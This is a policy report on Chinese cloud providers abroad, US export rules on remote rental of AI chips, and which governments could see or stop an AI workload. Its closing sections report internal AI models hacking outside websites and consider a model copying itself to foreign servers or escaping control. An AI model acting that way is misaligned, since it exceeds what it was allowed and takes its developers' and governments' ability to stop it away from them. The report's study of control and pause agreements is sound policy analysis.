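The markets where Chinese clouds have the best chance are relatively small. The United States, China and Europe account for 78% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure, according to ITPro. The other 22% covers Southeast Asia, the Middle East, Latin America and Africa, as well as rich countries such as Japan. Alibaba is also growing in Europe, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google are well established.

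Chinese cloud companies usually share their overseas locations with competitors. According to Xinhua's *Microsoft expands Malaysia cloud infrastructure* (2026), Microsoft opened a region near Kuala Lumpur in 2026 and is now building another in Johor Bahru. Alibaba's newest Malaysian data centres are in the same state, and Tencent plans to build data centres there too. Customers in Johor will be able to choose between American and Chinese providers based on price, service and politics.

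Chinese AI models are more widely used abroad than Chinese cloud services. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes requests to many model providers, Chinese models processed nearly 61.2 trillion tokens in one week of September 2026, according to media reports that Ma cites. That is almost 9 trillion a day, or about 6% of China's total daily use in March. Many of these models are free to download, so American data centres probably handled some of that traffic.

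## How far US export rules reach into data centres abroad

A Chinese company needs a US licence to buy Nvidia's best chips for a data centre in Malaysia, but until 19 November 2026 it could rent the same chips from a Malaysian owner without one. On that date, a new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, extended the licence requirement to large rentals at data centres in any foreign country.

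### Chip, destination, buyer and user

BIS can claim authority over a chip in a foreign data centre based on the technology in the chip, its destination country or where its buyer is headquartered. Since November, BIS can also do so based on where a company using the chip remotely is headquartered.

A licence requirement can apply only to items that US export rules cover. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and many never pass through the United States, but the "foreign direct product rule" still brings them under American rules. It covers certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or factory equipment. A foreign product with only a small share of American content is often exempt from US controls. However, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the November rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that this exemption is not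 available for the new data centre control. An Nvidia chip therefore remains covered after a Malaysian company builds it into a server.

Controls based on destination are the simplest to apply, since an exporter normally knows where a shipment is going. The United States began requiring licences for advanced chips bound for China in October 2022, and in November 2023 it added many other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Malaysia and Singapore were not among them, so local companies could still buy H100s without a licence.

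The November 2023 rule also introduced a test based on the buyer's headquarters. A company needs a licence for advanced chips, wherever it plans to install them, if it or its ultimate parent is based in China, another D:5 country or Macau. D:5 is the US list of more than 20 countries under an arms embargo, including Russia and Iran. Without this test, Alibaba could have ordered H100s for a data centre in Frankfurt under the same rules as a German company.

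Chinese developers could rent chips abroad and pass all three tests. If a Malaysian company with Malaysian owners bought chips for a data centre in Johor, no party to the sale was Chinese, even if a Chinese developer was going to use every chip. Under the November 2026 rule, the location of the developer's headquarters also matters.

### From the 2023 rule to the 2026 rule

The 2023 rule was meant to close loopholes in the 2022 controls, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023). In its last week in office, the Biden administration went much further with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with terms that varied by country tier, and restricted exports of some AI models' weights.

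The US trade association for chip companies, SIA (2025), strongly objected to the rule, saying that the government had written it without formal consultation or accurate data and that it could undermine US leadership. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but left it in the regulations for another 18 months.

That left companies unsure which rules still applied, because the Diffusion Rule had also restated some of BIS's earlier guidance. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued new guidance that overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies still needed licences. This confirmed that the rules depend on where the buyer is headquartered, but it didn't stop those subsidiaries from renting.

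BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to export controls, and it took the same position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The reasoning was that a customer who runs a job on a distant machine receives the results but not the machine or its technology, so no controlled item has been exported. Few people in 2009 would have expected a foreign company to rent tens of thousands of AI chips this way.

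On 12 January 2026, the US House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026). The Senate version has sponsors from both parties (Mondaq, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*), but the bill had not become law when BIS issued its own rule on 16 November.

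Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, according to BIS (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the week before that the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power.

### Chinese companies renting in Southeast Asia

Chinese companies were renting restricted chips well before the Megaspeed affair. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* reports that iFlytek, which has been on a US trade blacklist since 2019, gained access to Nvidia's A100 chips through cloud services and other third parties. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* described a larger arrangement in Indonesia, where a local telecom company bought about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips that INF Tech, a Shanghai developer, was to use.

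Renting chips in data centres abroad had legal as well as practical advantages for Chinese companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called remote access a "path of least resistance" for companies seeking to avoid limits on chip exports. A company could rent computing power in Johor under an ordinary contract, without having to hide chips from customs or go without the manufacturer's support, as smugglers do. Beijing's instruction to use Nvidia hardware only abroad gave Chinese companies another reason to rent there.

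There is no public count of the chips Chinese companies rented in the region. The largest reported figure is for Megaspeed alone. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. At $40,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes for a B300, that would buy 300,000 chips. The real number is uncertain because the total may include servers, cheaper chips and orders that Nvidia never delivered. Even a third of 300,000 would give Megaspeed more computing power than Huawei's site at Horinger.

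### What investigators suspect about Megaspeed

Megaspeed rented computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Under BIS's long-standing position, such renting did not in itself break export rules. However, US officials suspect Megaspeed of sending advanced Nvidia chips on to China. Doing so without a licence would have broken rules that existed long before November.

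The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list a month later. American agents and Singaporean police then inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, who left that August, and the Justice Department took over the criminal investigation. Singapore has been separately investigating possible false declarations about server purchases since February 2025, according to Greenwood and Cameron (2026), in *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*.

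Megaspeed denies breaking any rules. It says BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia inspected it repeatedly over six months and found no evidence of illicit transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia says an investigation disproved the claims. Both companies have an interest in that conclusion. The Justice Department has not closed its case, and in mid-November it was still referring to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

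The distinction between renting and diversion could become less clear in court. Morrison Foerster says the November rule contains "contestable assertions" about whether some earlier data centre deployments with Chinese remote users were legal. A company that relied on the 2009 opinion may therefore have to defend deals it made before the rule existed.

### What the November rule requires

BIS's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) creates two licence requirements, each with its own exemption.

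| | Data centre licence | Five-country licence |
|---|---|---|
| What needs a licence | Supplying advanced chips to a data centre that provides more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau | Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferring them within those countries |
| Where the data centre is | Any foreign country | One of the five |
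| Exemption | Commercial recommender systems | Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, if the supplier files reports |

The new data centre requirement depends on where the customer is headquartered, so it covers a Norwegian data centre with a large Chinese tenant. Some press coverage confuses it with a ban on supplying data centres in embargoed countries, which already faced controls.

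An exemption from one requirement doesn't apply to the other. Microsoft can bring chips into Johor without the five-country licence if the supplier files reports. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), these reports are monthly. If Microsoft then rents more than 12 million TPP of those chips to a Chinese AI developer, it still needs the data centre licence.

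The recommender exemption covers systems that choose which videos or products to show a user, which BIS considers less of a security threat. ByteDance is an obvious beneficiary because TikTok depends on recommendations. But compliance will be hard to check, because the GPUs that rank videos can also train a language model, and a data centre operator may not be able to tell which of these a customer is doing without looking closely at its work.

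The five-country requirement changes little for Chinese cloud companies. Alibaba has six of its 18 overseas regions in those countries, but it already needed a licence as a Chinese buyer. The requirement creates a new obstacle for local companies that could previously buy Nvidia chips freely, including those that planned to rent them to Chinese customers. The list doesn't include the Philippines or any country in western Europe, but the Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting other officials.

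The rule also makes it harder for some chip designers to use foreign factories. A chip manufacturer must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip unless it has grounds to conclude otherwise. BIS has left fewer ways to overcome that presumption when the designer is in a place where exports require a licence. This should make it harder for a Chinese company to get AI chips by ordering them through a subsidiary elsewhere.

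### How BIS regulates rentals through the chip

BIS regulated the chips and didn't declare cloud computing to be an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the chips needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data centre serving Chinese companies above the threshold. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, so a seller can't avoid the rule by declining to ask. BIS also expects sellers and data centres to check who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

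A data centre might start with local tenants and sign up a Chinese one later. Export law already treats a change in an item's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer, even if nobody moves the item. Under the new rule, the owner or operator must therefore get a licence before taking the new tenant above the threshold, even if it had no part in the original purchase from Nvidia.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they must stop providing the service or "face future export restrictions". The threat is strongest against companies that need a steady supply of new chips. An owner that already has all the chips it wants has less to lose, although it still needs spare parts and may want to expand.

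BIS will consider licence applications case by case, so the rule doesn't ban all large rentals to Chinese companies. Its effect will depend heavily on how many licences BIS grants. The government can change that number without writing another rule, and that flexibility is useful in trade talks with Beijing. President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping, on the day the administration issued the rule.

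### Why 12 million TPP is about 760 H100s

Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher just by using shorter numbers. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. In 8-bit arithmetic it is twice as fast with half the bit length, so the score is the same. If a chip's score differs between formats, the highest one counts.

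Aggregate TPP adds up the scores of all the chips. Dividing 12 million by 15,800 gives about 760 H100s.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Number of chips in 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 5,000 | 2,400 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 220 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 | 8,000 | 1,500 |

The threshold is low for a data centre. It can be reached with 760 H200s, which need just under 1 megawatt when installed in eight-chip servers that draw 10.2 kilowatts each. It can also be reached with 220 B300s, enough to fill just over three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. The Indonesian deployment of 2,300 Blackwell chips would have exceeded the threshold several times over.

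The Diffusion Rule had a more generous exception for small orders. According to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025), it allowed any one recipient up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year, which is about 1,700 H100s. That limit applied to purchases and would have reset every year, while the new one applies to computing power supplied to customers from D:5 countries and Macau.

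TPP measures speed, so the total doesn't depend on how long a customer uses the chips. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s for a weekend uses 48,000 chip-hours and exceeds the threshold. One that rents 700 all year uses more than 6 million chip-hours and stays below it.

The limit applies to "linked data centres" as a group, so a company can't avoid it just by dividing its chips between buildings. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two halls in Johor used together to train one model would almost certainly be counted together. A cloud company's normal network may also link all its sites across several countries, and Morrison Foerster advises such companies to consider separating the computing they supply to Chinese customers.

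Whether different customers' computing power is counted together matters just as much. If it isn't, a data centre could rent 700 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese companies without ever needing a licence. BIS's explanation refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in others. The plural suggests a combined total, and a cautious operator will add up its customers' computing power until BIS clarifies this. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of calculating the total as issues to raise.

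### The US position on Huawei's Ascend chips

The United States also claims some authority over chips that Huawei designs and a Chinese factory makes. On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule and issued guidance on advanced Chinese AI chips, naming the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. In its first public statement, BIS said that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. It soon replaced that sentence with a warning about the risks of using them.

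The argument starts from the same foreign direct product rule that covers Nvidia's Taiwanese-made chips. BIS presumes that Huawei designed its Ascend chips with American software or technology, or that a factory made them on equipment derived from it, or both. If so, the companies involved needed US licences, which BIS believes they probably did not have. Another rule, General Prohibition 10, forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, service or use an item they know was involved in a violation. A company in Bangkok that rents out Ascend chips could therefore break US law without dealing with any American company.

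Each step in the US legal case for restricting Ascend chips is open to challenge. BIS presumes a violation without having to prove one for each chip, and a buyer can try to show that the supplier had permission. Many governments also reject the claim that American equipment in a factory gives Washington permanent control over the factory's products. China's commerce ministry responded in May 2025 by threatening legal action against anyone who helped carry out the US measures. A multinational bank could therefore risk an American penalty for using Ascend chips and a Chinese one for refusing them on American orders.

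The guidance came out before Huawei introduced the Ascend 950, but its reasoning probably covers that chip too. The 950's total processing performance (TPP) is about 8,000, above the 4,800 at which US rules treat a data centre chip as advanced regardless of its size, and SMIC relies on imported equipment to make the chip. Huawei began offering the 950 to overseas customers eleven days after the November rule took effect. If any of those chips are in Thailand or Singapore, the US government could claim that both rules apply.

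Such a claim is hard to enforce inside China, where American officials can't inspect a data centre without permission and most users have little to lose in the United States. It carries more weight abroad. A bank or telecom company in Southeast Asia that depends on American software, dollar payments and Nvidia chips for other projects may avoid Ascend even if its lawyers think BIS is wrong. Malaysia announced and withdrew its plan for 3,000 Ascend units within about a week of the guidance, so American pressure plausibly caused the withdrawal, though this is not established.

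### Does the rule close the main gap?

The November change probably closes the main legal gap outside the United States for training large models. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes it as closing a loophole, and before November there was no upper limit on how much computing power a Chinese company could rent. OpenAI's 100-day training run for GPT-4 used 25,000 A100s, with a combined TPP of about 125 million. With a TPP of 12 million, the same run would take nearly three years.

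Inference is easier to fit under the threshold. A developer could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated owners and run separate copies of its model at each site. If it spread users' requests across all ten, BIS could argue that the sites balanced workloads and were therefore linked. But the link would be in the developer's software, and each owner might not know about the other nine. BIS would find it even harder to treat the sites as one if the developer ran a separate service for each country.

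The rule may also leave a gap inside the United States. It controls exports and transfers abroad, and BIS's summary describes its target as "overseas data centers". A Chinese company might therefore still be able to rent computing in Virginia that would now require a licence in Johor. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the Remote Access Security Act aims to bring some foreign use of computing in the United States under export controls. In the meantime, US authorities can at least inspect the machines at an American site and give orders to the operator.

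### Can BIS enforce it?

An inspector can count the chips in a data centre and check their serial numbers, but needs customer contracts, payment records and usage logs to tell who has logged in from Shanghai. The rule also covers indirect access, so a Chinese developer can't lawfully use a reseller to get around it, but a reseller with false ownership papers could still deceive an honest operator. Enforcement can also be slow. About two years after the Commerce Department began its inquiry into Megaspeed, the government still hadn't said publicly whether the company had broken the law.

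The scale of the business makes checks easier. At $2 per chip-hour, a customer renting 760 H100s all year would pay about $13 million, and a data centre would normally want to know a good deal about a customer that large before reserving the machines. ABC News reports that data centres serving companies from China and other listed countries will have to identify their end users, so BIS may also learn more about who is renting chips. Companies evading the rule have to lie to a supplier, which wasn't necessary before November.

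Lenders and suppliers can also, in effect, enforce the rule long before BIS punishes anyone. The freeze on $480 million for Aolani Cloud's data centre for ByteDance followed the new restrictions on Malaysia and Singapore. A bank can refuse a loan because it doubts the chips will arrive, even without proof that the tenant will break US rules.

Washington has threatened governments as well as companies. BIS may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, tighten chip controls on them or lower their status in the US export system. Malaysia and Singapore have strong reasons to cooperate, since American companies are also building data centres there. But tariffs or a chip embargo would also hurt those companies' customers, so the threat may be more useful against a government that openly ignores the rule than against one that inspects too little.

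### Will customers turn to Chinese chips?

Critics of earlier controls warned that they would hurt American companies. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* argued that the bills in Congress, including the Remote Access Security Act, would probably slow AI development in the United States as well as limit its adversaries. SIA had made a similar case against the Diffusion Rule. The concern with the November rule is that Southeast Asian companies waiting for a licence will buy from Huawei, which could then build a following among foreign developers.

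That could happen over several years, but in the short term Huawei has few chips to spare from its home market. A Malaysian owner that switches to Ascend must also move its software and accept the legal risk in the May 2025 guidance. Local companies that want only a few hundred Nvidia chips will often find it simpler to rent them from an American cloud provider, which is exempt from the five-country licence.

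The Chinese tenants are more likely to switch, because they have fewer choices. Beijing discouraged them from using Nvidia chips at home, and Washington has now restricted their use of those chips abroad. Those that can't get a licence will have to compete for Ascends, keep their foreign rentals small or, if both governments allow it, rely on H200s at home. The January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) also requires Chinese buyers of H200s to screen out unauthorised remote users. More demand for Ascends will help Huawei raise prices and justify new production, but it won't supply the high-bandwidth memory that Huawei lacks.

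## Who could see or stop an AI workload in a Chinese-run data centre

US export rules have little force over a Huawei chip in Inner Mongolia, but Beijing has authority over the data centre and the company that runs it. If Huawei runs a data centre in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia has authority over the building too.

What a government can see depends largely on what the cloud company running the data centre can see. The company knows which account is renting a server and roughly how hard the chips are working, because it bills the customer and supplies the power. It may know little else if the customer rents whole servers, installs its own software and encrypts its files. The company can see much more when a customer sends questions to a hosted model, because every question passes through the company's software.

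### What Chinese law requires at home

China's Cybersecurity Law requires companies that run networks to keep logs for at least six months and to help police and state security agencies protect national security and investigate crimes (CSET, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2026, a translation that includes the October 2025 amendments). Many of the orders officials can give under the law concern information, such as telling a company to stop transmitting banned content and delete it. Their powers are wider in an emergency. After a cybersecurity incident, they can require network operators to take whatever measures are necessary to keep the harm from spreading, which could include switching off servers. The State Council, China's cabinet, can also approve temporary restrictions on network traffic in a particular region.

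The Data Security Law deals more directly with access. According to DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), police and state security agencies that want data must go through strict approval procedures, and companies must then cooperate. A company that refuses can be fined up to 500,000 yuan (about $74,000). A company that gives data stored in mainland China to a foreign court or police force without Beijing's approval can be fined up to 5 million yuan and lose its business licence. Even the larger fine is small for Alibaba, but cloud companies in China also depend on officials for permits, energy quotas and state customers, which probably gives them a stronger reason to cooperate.

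China also requires developers to register and test their models. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) calls the country's AI regulations the world's most extensive and detailed. The early ones dealt with how AI creates and spreads information online. Later ones cover companion chatbots and the labelling of AI-generated content, and safeguards for AI agents are starting to appear. Since the system grew out of controls on what the public sees, it is probably a weaker check on models that a developer uses only internally. Officials also can't tell from a register of models which data centres are running copies.

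### What Chinese law requires abroad

The Cybersecurity Law applies to networks "within" the People's Republic, which here means the mainland but not Hong Kong. The Data Security Law has the same basic scope but also imposes liability for handling data abroad in ways that harm China's national security, its public interest, or the rights of its citizens and organisations. China's personal information law also covers processing abroad that serves or analyses people in China, according to Chambers and Partners' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026). If a Dutch company stores its invoices on an Alibaba server in Amsterdam, none of these laws would normally apply to the invoices.

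Article 7 of China's *National Intelligence Law* (2017) obliges every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Article 10 lets intelligence agencies use the means they need "domestically and abroad", as quoted by a member of a Canadian parliamentary committee on openparliament.ca. Intelligence officers can also enter restricted premises, question people and read files, according to the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*. It is unclear from these articles whether the duty to help covers Alibaba's Dutch subsidiary. Tanner's *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017) describes the law's obligations as ill-defined and open-ended.

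Beijing may not need to settle that question, because it can go to the parent company in China. Baker McKenzie's *Data disclosure requirements* lists courts, prosecutors, police and state security bureaus among the bodies that can demand data from a cloud provider based in China. If engineers in Hangzhou can log in to servers in Amsterdam, an order to the parent could reach data there. Alibaba could reduce the risk by giving passwords only to local staff, or by letting customers hold their own encryption keys, but it would still own the subsidiary and could replace the staff.

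There is no well-documented public case of Beijing using these laws to read data or stop a job in a foreign cloud region, but that is only weak evidence of restraint. In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Cory (2026) pointed out that China has no independent courts able to review state access to data and no rule that would reveal when access occurs. The best-documented orders to Chinese technology companies concern hardware, such as the instruction to use Nvidia chips only abroad. They suggest that Beijing can influence how the companies run their foreign operations, but not that it has read any customer's files.

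### What a host country can do

A host government usually has the most direct power over a data centre. Its police can enter the building and seize a server, and its courts can order the operator to hand over records or close an account. It can also refuse the permits a new site needs, or cut off the electricity. Cutting the power to stop one job also stops the work of every other customer in the building. A court order can target a single account, but works best if the operator cooperates.

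Many governments also have data residency rules, which require companies to keep certain data inside the country. These rules help local courts and regulators obtain the data, but they don't stop a foreign parent company from logging in remotely. This is one reason European policy has shifted its focus from where data is stored to who controls the provider.

On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act as the centrepiece of its technological sovereignty package. The Act would sort cloud services into four levels. The requirements below come from Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026), and the last column is an inference from them.

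| Level | Main requirement | Could Alibaba qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data stored and processed on infrastructure in the EU | Probably |
| 2 | Proven independence from non-EU countries, and an open account of where the software comes from | Doubtful |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, with citizenship rules for staff | Only if the Commission recognised Chinese providers |
| 4 | Full control over the software supply chain, with no interference from a non-EU country | No |

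The Commission designed the upper levels largely with American companies in mind. The CLOUD Act lets US authorities demand data from US-controlled providers, so the big American clouds could not reach levels 3 or 4 without significant corporate changes, according to Mondaq's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans*. China's intelligence law creates a similar problem for Alibaba. The Commission expects only about 1% of workloads to need level 4.

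The levels would matter mainly to governments, and a private Dutch retailer could still choose Alibaba. Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026) describes the criteria as a way for public bodies to judge whether a cloud service is safe from foreign control. Each member state would decide which level each part of its public sector needs, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*.

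The act was still a proposal on 18 November 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Some stakeholders, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory, while Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, expect it to preserve the status quo, partly because it treats dependence on foreign clouds as an information security risk. Its sovereignty levels would change which clouds public bodies buy from, but would do little to help a government stop a job that is already running.

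Alibaba has adopted the language of sovereignty in its marketing. When it opened its Paris data centres, two weeks after the Commission published the package, it promised European businesses "sovereign" services (Huang, 2026, *Alibaba Cloud expands in France amid Europe's data sovereignty push*). For the Amsterdam region, it stressed that customers could keep data in the Netherlands and within Europe (Woollacott, 2026, *Alibaba Cloud's European push continues with first public cloud region*). Keeping data there is sovereignty in the level 1 sense, but Alibaba would still own the service.

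In Malaysia, much of the pressure has come from outside the country. Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over Nvidia chips, bought nearly $2 billion of them through a Malaysian subsidiary, according to Asia Times. In April 2026 Bridge Data Centers, owned by the American investment firm Bain Capital, removed Megaspeed from its Malaysian site. No court had found Megaspeed guilty of anything, so a landlord can remove a tenant well before a government proves its case.

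Malaysian officials can go into these buildings too. Megaspeed says the trade ministry was among the bodies that inspected it. But a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times noted that foreign governments have no obligation to help Washington identify the ultimate owner of a chip buyer. Malaysia wants data centre investment from both the US and China, so it has reason to inspect enough to satisfy Washington without driving Chinese customers away.

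### Four workloads compared

The table lists who could realistically use each power. A host government could also block imports or refuse building permits in any of the four cases.

| Workload | Who can deny it chips | Who can see it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Dutch firm using a Chinese model in Alibaba's Amsterdam region | The United States, for new Nvidia chips | Alibaba; Dutch authorities with a legal order; Beijing, if Alibaba helps | Alibaba; Dutch authorities; Beijing, through Alibaba |
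| A Chinese laboratory renting 2,000 H100-class chips from a Malaysian operator | The United States | The operator, in part; Malaysia; Beijing, through the laboratory; the United States, through licensing | The operator or its landlord; Malaysia; Beijing, through the laboratory; the United States, by threatening the operator's chip supply |
| A Saudi customer on Ascend chips in a Huawei-run centre (hypothetical) | Huawei and Beijing; the United States only indirectly | Huawei; Saudi authorities; Beijing, through Huawei | Huawei; Saudi authorities; Beijing, through Huawei |
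| A Chinese firm on Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia | Huawei and Beijing; the United States only by limiting future production | The operator and Chinese authorities | The operator and Chinese authorities |

Alibaba may not have AI chips at its Amsterdam site. If the Dutch firm uses Alibaba's model service through Frankfurt instead, German authorities take the place of Dutch ones. Alibaba could give a Dutch court files stored in Amsterdam without breaching China's Data Security Law, which restricts only data stored in mainland China. It would need Beijing's approval to hand over any of the customer's billing records that it keeps in Hangzhou.

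The US government could refuse Alibaba a licence for new Nvidia chips in Amsterdam, but BIS said in its May 2026 guidance that it would not make data centres stop using restricted chips they were already running. Alibaba also has a region in Virginia, so an American court might try to order it to hand over data from Amsterdam, though Alibaba would probably resist.

Alibaba could close the Dutch firm's account within minutes, but the firm might still be able to use the model. Anyone can download many of the Qwen models, so the firm could install a copy with a Dutch provider. Being able to stop a job on one machine is a weaker power than being able to stop a model. The United States had the stronger power over Anthropic's Fable 5 because Anthropic kept control of the model.

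The Malaysian case gives Washington the most influence. The laboratory's 2,000 chips have more than two and a half times the computing power that the November rule allows without a licence. If the operator rented them out without one and didn't plan to buy more American chips, Washington would need Malaysia's help to stop the job. Beijing has no authority over the Malaysian machines, but it can order the laboratory to explain its work or end it.

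Huawei has a cloud region in Riyadh but has not confirmed that it uses Ascend chips there, so the Saudi case is hypothetical. The US warning about using Ascend chips might deter a Saudi customer but couldn't stop one that was willing to take the legal risk. Huawei and Beijing would both lose most of their access if the customer bought the equipment and ran it alone.

In Inner Mongolia, the building, operator, customer and chip designer are all under one government. The national monitoring platform can show officials how busy the site is, though probably not what it is computing. Outsiders can at least tell that a large site exists, as Epoch AI's estimate for Horinger shows. The United States can try to restrict the foreign memory and machinery that Huawei needs for its next chips, but it could stop a job on chips already installed only by persuading Beijing or by sabotage.

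### Two governments and a dangerous AI system

The Inner Mongolia case becomes much more serious if the job is dangerous, such as training a system that its developer can't control or running a copy of a model without its developer's permission. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that internal models had hacked outside websites, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Both companies paused training on new models and largely restarted after strengthening their safeguards. They could pause because they controlled the models. If an American model copied itself to a Chinese operator's servers, its developer and the US government would both need Chinese help to stop it.

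One worry is that no government can halt AI development alone if two countries have large pools of computing power. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The researchers, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI, conclude that the two countries have to stop together. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used a similar premise to reject a pause altogether, saying the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't.

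Rivalry also slows cooperation. Sheehan thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer and shares some of what it did with the other. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* warns that competition over chips and military uses would raise doubts in any talks about intent, access and verification. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose limiting the talks to technical risks and keeping export controls off the agenda. That might make the talks easier to sustain, but it would exclude the main tool Washington uses to limit China's computing power.

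### How visible are large training runs?

Training a leading model takes a lot of specialised hardware, which is the best argument against this pessimism. Scher and colleagues propose that the two governments find this hardware through supply chain records, electricity use, inspections and whistleblowers. The proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

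The time needed to reach these limits depends on the number of chips. The figures below assume that each H100 achieves 40% of its peak FP16 speed, which is good for a training cluster.

| Cluster | Time to reach 10<sup>22</sup> | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s (one server) | 37 days | 10 years |
| 760 H100s | 9 hours | 39 days |
| 2,000 H100s | 3.5 hours | 15 days |
| 10,000 H100s | 42 minutes | 3 days |

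The Chinese laboratory in Malaysia could therefore reach the proposed ban's training limit in about two weeks. A customer just below the US threshold of roughly 760 H100s would need less than six weeks. An agreement to limit training would have to account for how long a customer uses the chips, which the US threshold does not.

These numbers weaken the claim that dangerous training runs are easy to spot. The largest clusters are few and use as much electricity as a city, but 760 H100s need only about a megawatt, which many ordinary data centres can supply. A treaty with a lower limit therefore gives inspectors more sites to check. Scher and colleagues set the ban's limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because better algorithms get more capability from the same computing power. They estimate that DeepSeek's R1 took about four times as much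 training as the ban would allow.

Beijing can find Chinese clusters much more easily than Washington can. Its monitoring platform covers most of the country's official AI computing power, and state companies own many of the sites and the grid that supplies them. Outside estimates are far less exact. Epoch AI's lowest and highest estimates of smuggled chips differ by about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, enough for 130 clusters of 10,000 H100s. Most of those chips are probably not in secret training centres, but an American negotiator couldn't rule out a few such centres.

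Huawei's growth could make verification harder. Scher and colleagues propose tracking new AI chips through the supply chain, which only a few companies dominate. Washington can track Nvidia's chips with help from Nvidia and Taiwan, but it would need China's help to count Huawei's Ascend chips made in China. Export controls have given Chinese companies more reason to buy those chips.

### Would Beijing stop a dangerous system?

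The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, argues that China has selfish reasons to cooperate, because a rogue AI that caused chaos across the country could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. It suspects that Chinese leaders worry more about an American company rushing out a dangerous model than about their own developers, whom they believe they can control. In a speech at the launch of China's World AI Cooperation Organization, Xi Jinping called on governments to "ensure that AI is always under human control".

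This argument is strong for a system that has already escaped. No government gains from an AI that breaks into its banks, and Chinese officials could order a state-owned operator to shut down servers without a long court case. But they would first have to know about the incident, and a local operator or developer might hide it to avoid punishment. Officials might also hide it from foreigners.

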